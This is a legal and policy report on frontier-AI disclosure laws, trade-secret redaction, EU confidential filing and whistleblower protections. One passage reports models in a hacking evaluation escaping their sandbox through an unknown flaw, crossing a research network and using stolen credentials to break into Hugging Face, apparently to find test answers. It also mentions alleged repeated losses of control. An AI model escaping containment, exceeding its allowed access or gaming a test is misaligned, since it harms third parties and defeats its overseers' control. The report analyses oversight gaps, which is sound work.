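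Preventing mass deaths is a more important purpose than helping consumers compare chatbots. Publication would also let other developers adopt the better test and let outside scientists look for flaws in it. But the state would have to explain why a regulator could not check the method in private. The developer could also argue that it alone was paying for something that benefits everyone, including its competitors. On these facts, a developer that built the test under a promise of secrecy would have a strong claim, and one that built it after a clear warning would probably lose.

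The state would have a much better case if developers had to file their testing methods to get a licence to sell advanced models, and the licensing law made no promise of secrecy and explained when the regulator could publish. Those filings would resemble the data that Monsanto submitted after September 1978. Because the date of filing mattered in *Monsanto*, even a test invented before the licensing law might lose protection if the developer chose to submit it afterwards.

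The state would still have to show that the licence is a real benefit. Under the doctrine of "unconstitutional conditions", a government cannot always require someone to give up a constitutional right in return for permission to do something. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat selling raisins as a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for part of a farmer's crop. It distinguished *Monsanto*, which concerned permission to sell dangerous chemicals. A developer would argue that selling its model is like selling raisins, while the state would compare it to selling pesticides. The state's comparison is stronger for a model that might help build weapons than for an ordinary writing assistant, so a licence limited to the most capable models would be easier to defend.

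If the state offers to compensate the developer for its losses, the court has little reason to stop publication, and the dispute becomes about price. An arbitrator could estimate what a competitor would have paid for the test and how long it would have stayed secret. The state might decide that only some methods are worth buying. It could also avoid much of the expense by publishing the results and letting a regulator examine the method confidentially.

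### Writing disclosure laws that survive

Musser gives legislators four pieces of advice, meant to reduce legal risk rather than predict court rulings. First, they should not treat transparency as the answer to every problem with AI, because a rule that sets a measurable standard may protect people without exposing secrets. Second, when they require companies to file information, they should avoid promising secrecy and say clearly when that information could be published. Third, they should provide a route to compensation, such as arbitration, so that a court need not strike down the whole statute. Finally, they should be ready to defend the law by arguing that governments have more freedom to act without paying compensation in emergencies and to protect public health.

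Hattingh recommends that trade-secret exemptions not apply, from the start, when the public needs the information to understand a catastrophic risk, and that the state be able to challenge a company's claims. Legislators often exempt trade secrets to make a transparency law easier to pass and defend. But Hattingh warns that if developers invest for years under an unconditional exemption, they can later claim a reasonable expectation that it will continue. A legislature that then wants to narrow it, perhaps after an accident, may have to compensate them.

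The Oregon case supports this advice. Judge Carlos Bea disagreed with the other two judges about free speech but joined them in rejecting the takings claim, because Oregon's trade secret law had long included a public-interest exception. Drug manufacturers could not reasonably have expected absolute protection.

Opponents argue that exceptions of this kind discourage investment in developing useful secrets. xAI argued that companies will not spend heavily on new products if they cannot protect the methods behind them. Bloomberg Law's *Pharma Group Tells Justices Oregon Law Threatens Trade Secrets* (2026) reports a similar complaint from drug manufacturers, who say that publication makes their secrets worthless. Unlike a patent holder, a developer forced to publish a trade secret gets nothing in return unless the law provides for it.

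This argument is strongest for methods that are expensive to discover but easy to copy, such as the one-day test. A developer forced to publish such methods might spend less on safety testing and wait for others to do the work. The argument is weaker for a statement that a model was trained on public web pages and licensed books, because the statement gives a competitor little to copy. Legislators can also require disclosure while preserving much of the incentive to invest. The 1978 pesticide law gave companies ten years of exclusive use of data supporting certain new products, and for a period after that, rivals had to pay to rely on the data.

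### Why the state can release its own secrets without paying

None of this law applies when the government publishes its own secrets. The Takings Clause protects private property, and an intelligence agency holds information on behalf of the government. If the president declassifies a CIA file, the agency cannot demand compensation, no matter how much it spent to get the information or how useful the secret was. The CIA could argue for redactions to the Senate's interrogation report in 2014, but it had no property right it could use to resist publication.

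Officials can still object that publication would endanger a source or reveal a method. Those who decide on declassification can weigh this harm to the country against the public's interest in knowing. A company can similarly argue that information is dangerous, but it can also object that publication would cost it money, a loss that trade secret law exists to prevent.

The distinction is less clear when a classified file contains a contractor's trade secrets. Declassification removes the national-security restriction but not the contractor's property rights. A federal employee who publishes the contractor's secrets without legal authority can be guilty of a crime under the Trade Secrets Act, and the contractor may have a claim to compensation if the government promised to keep them confidential.

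## Safety-disclosure laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

California's training-data law has no exemption for trade secrets, but newer laws on catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois let large developers redact trade secrets from the safety frameworks they must publish. Anyone can read the published frameworks, but few people can check what is missing. The European Union relies mainly on confidential filing, in which a developer gives officials the full text and the public a summary, so the public has to trust officials to check the full text.

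### What the three state laws have in common

California acted first, and the other two states copied much of its wording. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a broader law in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. In March 2026 she signed the amendments, which brought the law into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

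All three state laws cover developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company that trains such a model must publish basic facts about it, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

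The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

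A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities and what it does about them. The framework also covers the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks from models used internally. The developer writes the framework itself, but it breaks the law if it doesn't follow it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

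The redaction clauses are almost identical. A developer may remove what is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the original text for five years. These terms are stricter than METR's agreement with Anthropic, which let the company remove any non-public information. But they set no date for the secrecy to end, whereas an American official must set one when classifying a document.

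None of the three laws gives officials a right to read the redacted parts of a framework or a procedure for contesting the redactions. Commentary from before the laws passed may suggest otherwise, because drafts in New York and Illinois, as Hattingh described them in September 2025, would have let the attorney general request the unredacted framework. Neither enacted law includes that right.

An attorney general can still sue a developer for failing to publish a "compliant document", and a document with unnecessary redactions arguably does not comply. During the lawsuit, the state could demand the original text, which the developer should have kept under the five-year rule. But the attorney general would first have to suspect an improper redaction without seeing the redacted text.

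The laws also require only summaries of a developer's assessments, so it can leave out a sensitive detail without redacting anything.

### What the states receive in confidence

The three states also use confidential filing for reports on incidents and on risks from a developer's internal use of its models. A large developer must send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months. The summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, an office within the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the emergency management agency in Illinois. The public cannot obtain the summaries or the incident reports through public-records requests. California and Illinois restrict the summaries to staff with a "specific need to know", much as the federal government restricts classified files.

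Officials may share incident reports with other parts of government. In California and Illinois they must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets first, while New York lets the office decide whether to do so. Each state will publish a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents, beginning in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

The main differences concern timing, audits and penalties:

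| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in January 2027; frameworks and audits in January 2028 |
| **Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident** | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having enough facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after having enough facts to reasonably believe that one occurred |
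| **Outside audit** | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| **Who may see redacted text** | Nobody outside the company by express right | Nobody by express right, though the regulator can add filing rules | The auditor; officials receive a redacted audit report |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

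If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, a developer in any of the three states must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties in the table. All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers.

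New York's law is the easiest to strengthen without new legislation. The office that administers it can adopt further reporting rules, which under the law may include requiring developers to send it their frameworks. Such a rule could require the unredacted version, although developers would probably dispute whether the redaction clause allows this. The office recovers its costs from large developers in proportionate shares, so it can hire technical staff without relying on any company's goodwill. A large developer cannot lawfully operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share.

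### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure to verification. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer if that is later. Each audit has four stages:

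1. The developer chooses an auditor with experience of frontier-model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the fee but cannot make it depend on the result.
2. The auditor receives all the material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can make the auditor read it on company premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and impose confidentiality.
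3. The auditor writes and signs a report on whether the developer has substantially complied. It must explain any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and describe the information the auditor reviewed.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general.

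Unlike METR, the auditor has a legal right to documents. The audit also covers the section of the law that contains the redaction clause, so the auditor can examine whether the redactions were necessary. Commenting on an earlier draft, Hattingh doubted that auditors would do this well. He pointed out that resolving a disputed trade-secret claim takes evidence and argument, and that a private auditor chosen by the developer may have neither the interest nor the expertise.

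The developer can also redact the auditor's report, even if the auditor finds that the developer hid too much. State officials can request the report, but only with the permitted redactions. Another provision of the law exempts unredacted audit reports that officials hold from public-records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some by other means, perhaps during an investigation.

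The audit tests whether a developer follows the law and its own framework, not whether its models are safe. A company can therefore pass more easily by promising less in its framework. The audit is most useful when the framework makes specific promises, such as running a named test before release, because an auditor with the internal records can establish whether the company ran it.

California has since begun to regulate AI auditors, though SB 53 does not require frontier developers to hire them. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. One sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The other creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered people may not audit compliance with state law. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade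 association, opposed them because it feared that California would set its own standards before national and international ones were ready.

### Enforcement in California

The first public dispute under SB 53 was over whether a developer had followed its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI said that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous, according to Fortune (2026). The attorney general's department would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Developers write their own frameworks, so they can benefit from unclear wording.

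In July a far more serious event fell outside the law's reporting rules. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters off. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service connecting their isolated test environment to the outside. They moved through OpenAI's research network to reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, apparently to find the test answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own models, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

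SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, theft of model weights and loss of control over a model, count only if they cause death or injury. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face met none of these conditions.

The fourth kind is a closer fit. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that this exclusion covered OpenAI's test. That is arguable, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its developer. Even if the exclusion did not apply, a regulator would still have to show that the models used deception and that this demonstrated a materially higher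 catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois copied the same four definitions, so their shorter 72-hour reporting deadline would not have applied to the attack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used broader powers instead. He opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). The complaint's cover page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53 (California Attorney General's Office, *Complaint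 for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how carefully it controlled its tests, and that it has admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. No court has tested these allegations yet, but they show that an attorney general with subpoena power can still receive redacted pages and have to go to court for the rest.

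*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, defends the law as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. The developers have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and gives public bodies a role in verifying their claims. According to the study, California still has to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, and must build its capacity for evaluation. The Hugging Face case supports the first point. On evaluation, the law as enacted gives officials summaries and incident reports but no routine access to the records behind them.

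Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop further AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Agencies cannot remove a redaction right granted by statute, so giving officials access to the redacted text of developers' frameworks may require a new law.

### Confidential filing in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer must test the model, secure it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It must also keep detailed technical documentation and provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the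 European Commission that supervises these models.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the duties.

A signatory to the safety chapter gives the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of adopting it. The signatory also files a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market, explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. It can redact that report only where national security law requires, not to protect trade secrets. The signatory publishes summaries of both documents only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may remove sensitive commercial information and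 anything that would weaken its safeguards from those summaries.

Article 78 of the Act requires the officials, and any outside experts they employ, to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it. A person can ask the Commission for a document under the EU's general rules on access, but the Commission must refuse if releasing it would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure.

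The AI Office also has powers that no American state has given its regulator over frontier models:

- It can demand documents and information, and a developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can be fined.
- It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. It can do this when the documents are insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk.
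- The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

Fines under the EU AI Act can reach 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the limit would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of California's SB 53.

The code's deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Since the cybersecurity category includes cyberattacks, an incident like the one at Hugging Face would probably be reportable even if nobody was hurt.

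The duties on new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. The company can then challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission has said that for companies that signed the code, it will focus on whether they follow it. By early December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months, too short a time to tell how firmly it will use them.

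The AI Office has the legal power to compel records, choose who reads them and draw on public money, as the Senate did in its inquiry into the CIA. It is weakest on publication, so if its officials misread a report or decide not to act on it, outsiders may never learn enough to object. The American states require developers to publish their frameworks, which lets any researcher or journalist criticise them, even if parts are missing.

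### A sentence that Anthropic withheld

Anthropic wrote of its research speed-up that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", but included this sentence only in the private version of its August 2026 risk report. METR later quoted it.

California's SB 53 does not require Anthropic to publish the full report, so the company would not need to redact the sentence. It could leave the sentence out of both the public summary that accompanies a new model and the quarterly summary of internal risks it sends to the state.

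If Anthropic instead published the full report to comply with the law and blacked out the sentence, it would have to give a reason and keep the original for five years. It could argue that knowing such a speed-up was achievable would help rivals. This argument would be weak, since the public version already disclosed a significant speed-up and the sentence doesn't reveal how the company achieved it.

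Bonta might have a better case under the ban on misleading statements, because the public wording hid how close the estimate was to two. He would have to show that the statement concerned catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, and that the difference was material. Anthropic could answer that its central estimate was slightly below two, which would make the good-faith defence hard to overcome.

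The outcome in New York would be much the same, unless the regulator adopts a rule that requires fuller reports. In Illinois, from 2028, an auditor could demand the private version to check whether Anthropic had properly applied its threshold for the acceleration of AI research. The auditor could report that the company's public account was incomplete, but Anthropic could black out the quotation before publishing the audit report, and the attorney general would receive the same redacted copy.

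In the European Union, if the sentence were part of a model report, Anthropic could not remove it on commercial grounds, so the AI Office would see it. If it appeared only in a separate risk report, officials could still request that report. They could question Anthropic about the threshold but could not publish the sentence if it was a trade secret. European readers would therefore know no more than Californians, but a regulator with the power to restrict the model would have the same information as METR.

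### Who should review the redactions

Hattingh proposed two amendments while the state laws were still drafts, and none of the three enacted laws contains either. The first would bar a developer from redacting a trade secret if disclosure was "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about a catastrophic risk or the developer's protocols for managing it. The developer could still redact the passage on other grounds, such as national security, and legislators could exempt items like model weights outright.

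The second amendment would create a procedure for contesting redactions. The developer would send its proposed redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who would compare them with the legal standard. Before rejecting a redaction, the attorney general would hear the developer and let it suggest another way to convey the information. The developer would then publish the corrected framework. Legislators could make the review optional or mandatory, decide how strong the developer's evidence must be, or assign the review to an independent body.

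The two changes depend on each other in practice. If there were no reviewer, a developer would decide for itself whether the public needed to know its secret. Without a public-interest limit, a reviewer could reject false claims of trade secrecy but would have to accept genuine ones, however important the information was. Hattingh considers the limit more important, partly because it would weaken later takings claims.

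Keller and Aplin (2026), in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, oppose such broad exceptions. They expect exceptions for matters of significant public interest to be uncertain, cover too much and work poorly. They instead favour giving third parties a role in transparency and appointing stewards to act for the public interest.

Their objection is partly persuasive against Hattingh's first amendment. People can reasonably disagree about what the public needs to know, and a developer that cannot predict how that question will be decided may write less down. But the amendment is narrower than a general public-interest exception, because it covers only catastrophic risks and the protocols for managing them. Third-party review still requires a rule, because an auditor who reads a dangerous secret has to know whether to report it to officials, publish it or stay silent. In Illinois,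 the developer's right to redact largely determines the answer.

American chemicals law already limits companies' secrecy claims and requires officials to review many of them. Congress rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016, partly because companies had claimed confidentiality for large amounts of information with little scrutiny. Companies must now justify most confidentiality claims when they file them with the EPA. The agency must review nearly all claims that hide the identity of a chemical already on the market and at least a quarter of most other claims, normally within 90 days. Protection generally lapses after ten years unless the company renews and justifies the claim.

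If the EPA rejects a secrecy claim, it usually has to give the company 30 days' notice before releasing the information, during which the company can sue. Health and safety studies generally get no protection, although a company can still hide details that would reveal how it makes a chemical. The EPA can also disclose protected information if needed to prevent an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. Hattingh notes that a separate law on hazardous chemicals lets members of the public petition the agency to review a secrecy claim.

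A state could adapt this system for AI by reviewing every redaction that concerns a dangerous capability and a sample of the others. This would be harder to run than the chemical programme, because a chemical's name is a single fact, while a redacted paragraph in a risk report may mix a test result that the public needs with a method that a rival could copy. The reviewer would need enough technical knowledge to separate the two, and would have to work quickly, since a decision made after the next model's release is of little use. But only a handful of companies currently train models above the states' threshold, so a small expert office could read all of their frameworks.

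## OpenAI's exit agreements and the protection of whistleblowers

When a developer blacks out part of its safety framework, American officials have no routine way to read the missing text. Some of the developer's employees have read it, but whether they can safely tell anyone depends on their contracts and a patchwork of whistleblower laws.

A government can withdraw a clearance or prosecute a leak, but a company relies mainly on contracts and money to keep its secrets. Recruits sign a non-disclosure agreement when they join. Much of the pay at an AI start-up is equity, a share in the company's value that employees earn, or "vest", by staying for a set time. OpenAI was privately held in 2024, so its staff could normally sell their equity only when the company arranged a sale.

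### The exit agreements and OpenAI's reversal

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade departing employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Piper wrote that even admitting the agreement existed would breach it (quoted in Willison, 2024). People who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

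A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise. It covers opinions and public facts as well as secrets, so in that respect OpenAI's terms went further than the rules for former CIA officers. The CIA reviews former officers' manuscripts before publication but may block only classified material, so they can still criticise the agency's conduct in print. Officials also may not classify information to avoid embarrassment, which is much of the purpose of a non-disparagement agreement.

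OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said that the company had never taken back vested equity and that he had not known about the provision, in a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Days later, documents leaked to Vox showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms, Gizmodo reported. His signature does not prove that he had read the clause. In a court declaration in April 2025, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025).

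On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also released most of them from the non-disparagement terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The threat to cancel equity was harmful even though OpenAI had never carried it out, because people who stayed silent gave the company no reason to. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also included non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

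### The letter and the complaint

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former AI company employees published an open letter. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six stayed anonymous, four of whom were still at OpenAI. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account while governments did not. Ordinary whistleblower law would not help them much, because it concentrates on illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were legal. They asked companies for four commitments:

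1. Make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism about risks, and do not punish such criticism by withholding equity already earned.
2. Provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. Let current and former staff raise concerns openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

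The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should try it first. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, one of the signatories, distinguished trade secrets, which would help another organisation copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions or details of safety systems that give no competitive advantage. On this view, an employee could reveal that managers had overruled a safety team without revealing how the model works.

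OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A company hotline does not meet the request for a channel to regulators and outside experts. The computer scientist Kristian Hammond wrote in *The Open Letter* that the signatories had concentrated on legal protection and neglected AI's effects on society.

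In July, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's contracts. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they alleged that the agreements could penalise staff for taking concerns to federal regulators and made them give up federal whistleblower awards. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI insisted it had never tried to bar reports to regulators.

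Senator Chuck Grassley then wrote to Altman to request the revised agreements. He also asked how many times since 2023 employees had requested to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had allowed each request (Grassley, 2024). Grassley was in the minority on the Senate Budget Committee at the time and could not compel an answer. The SEC, which rarely confirms its investigations, appears to have announced no action against OpenAI over the agreements.

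### What federal law already protects

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A person can also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. An employer that fails to mention this immunity in its confidentiality agreements cannot collect extra damages or legal fees from an employee it did not inform.

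The immunity does not excuse breaking into files, and the statute does not mention claims for breach of contract. The immunity also does not always prevent a lawsuit. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurer sued an employee for taking company documents and giving them to his lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the outset because the employee had not yet shown that he took the documents only to report a suspected violation.

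The SEC's Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to impede people from contacting its staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that required departing employees to waive whistleblower awards. An award is worth 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected in a successful case with penalties above $1 million, so a waiver removes a strong incentive to report.

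Protection from retaliation depends on where the employee reports. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects only people who have reported to the SEC, as the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also covers internal reports of suspected fraud, but mainly at companies with publicly traded shares. Since Anthropic's listing in November 2026, it has therefore protected an employee who tells a manager that they think the company has misled investors about a safety threshold.

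Suppose an engineer in California believes the company's next training run will produce a model it cannot control, but the company has followed its safety framework, misled nobody and broken no law. The engineer has no suspected violation to report, so neither the trade secret immunity nor the SEC's rule applies. California's general whistleblower law also requires a suspected breach of law. New York's labour law is broader and protects a report to a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

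In a scenario closer to real events, Sayidali and colleagues suppose that an OpenAI employee had foreseen that a model could escape its test environment and reach Hugging Face, and had warned a government body. It is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee.

### Laws written with AI in mind

California's SB 53 and the European Union's whistleblower directive already protect some people in the engineer's position. A bill in Congress would protect more.

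| | SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive, as applied to the AI Act | Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can report** | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former staff, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and others with a work connection | Current and former employees and contractors |
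| **What they can report** | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or weak security that could let someone steal an advanced model |
| **Where they can report** | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate | The company or a public authority; the public in limited circumstances | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a manager or a colleague with power to act |
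| **Status** | In force since January 2026 | In force for the AI Act since August 2026 | Bill |

SB 53's special protection for whistleblowers depends on both the employee's job and the severity of the danger. A member of the risk team who reasonably fears that a model will kill more than 50 people can report a training run even if it is lawful, and a contract cannot prevent the report. The special protection does not cover someone who maintains the computers for the run, or anyone who fears a smaller disaster. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who reported monthly updates, and inform officers and directors of reports every quarter.

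In Europe, the engineer could argue that training an uncontrollable model defeats the purpose of the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks. Revealing a trade secret in a report does not infringe trade secret law if the person reasonably believes it is necessary to expose a breach. The directive protects a person who goes public only if the authorities failed to act in time, the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The EU's AI Office has accepted anonymous reports since November 2025. An employee in San Francisco can send one but would struggle to enforce European employment protection against an American employer.

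Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would let a person who suffers retaliation complain to the Department of Labor, and go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A successful claimant would get their job back, double the lost pay, and compensation. Employees could not sign these rights away or be forced into arbitration.

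The bill would protect the engineer from dismissal for warning Congress about the lawful training run, but the engineer might still be sued for revealing trade secrets. The bill forbids retaliation for "any lawful act" of reporting, while the immunity in the 2016 act covers only reports of suspected violations of law. The bill defines a failure to respond to a serious danger as an "AI violation" but doesn't make it illegal. A court would have to decide whether the immunity covers a report of such a failure, so Congress would do better to extend the immunity explicitly.

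The bill was still in a Senate committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in July in protest at the war in Iran. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with a text that only the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved. Neither the whistleblower bill nor the amendment appears to have become law by early December, and bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

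Another proposal would cover some of the same employees. *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky, 2026) announced a bill to protect people who report wrongdoing at companies under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices.

### What developers promise their staff

In October 2024 OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. The January 2026 version (OpenAI, 2026) lets staff and contractors report anonymously and go to outside authorities, including Congress, without telling the company first. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and normally to give an update within 30.

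The policy sets no such deadlines for safety concerns that involve no misconduct, and it does not treat its review of them as a formal investigation. The compliance team considers whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and can refer the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. The engineer might therefore learn that the proper executives had approved the training run, but not get an independent judgement on whether it was safe.

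In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) called the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer. AIWI is a nonprofit that advises insiders, and Koch is one of its leaders. AIWI found that OpenAI had wholly or partly followed 8 of its 13 recommendations. But the policy does not promise the monthly updates that SB 53 requires, and it offers no appeal. AIWI also warned that such policies usually create no enforceable rights for at-will employees in the United States. It cited research showing that in more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal law, the whistleblower had reported internally, though this may partly reflect how many whistleblowers report internally first.

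Anthropic's published policy is narrower. According to AIWI, it covers only suspected failures to follow the company's own safety framework and leaves other misconduct to policies that were not public. As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published a whistleblowing policy. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a private policy, while the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer.

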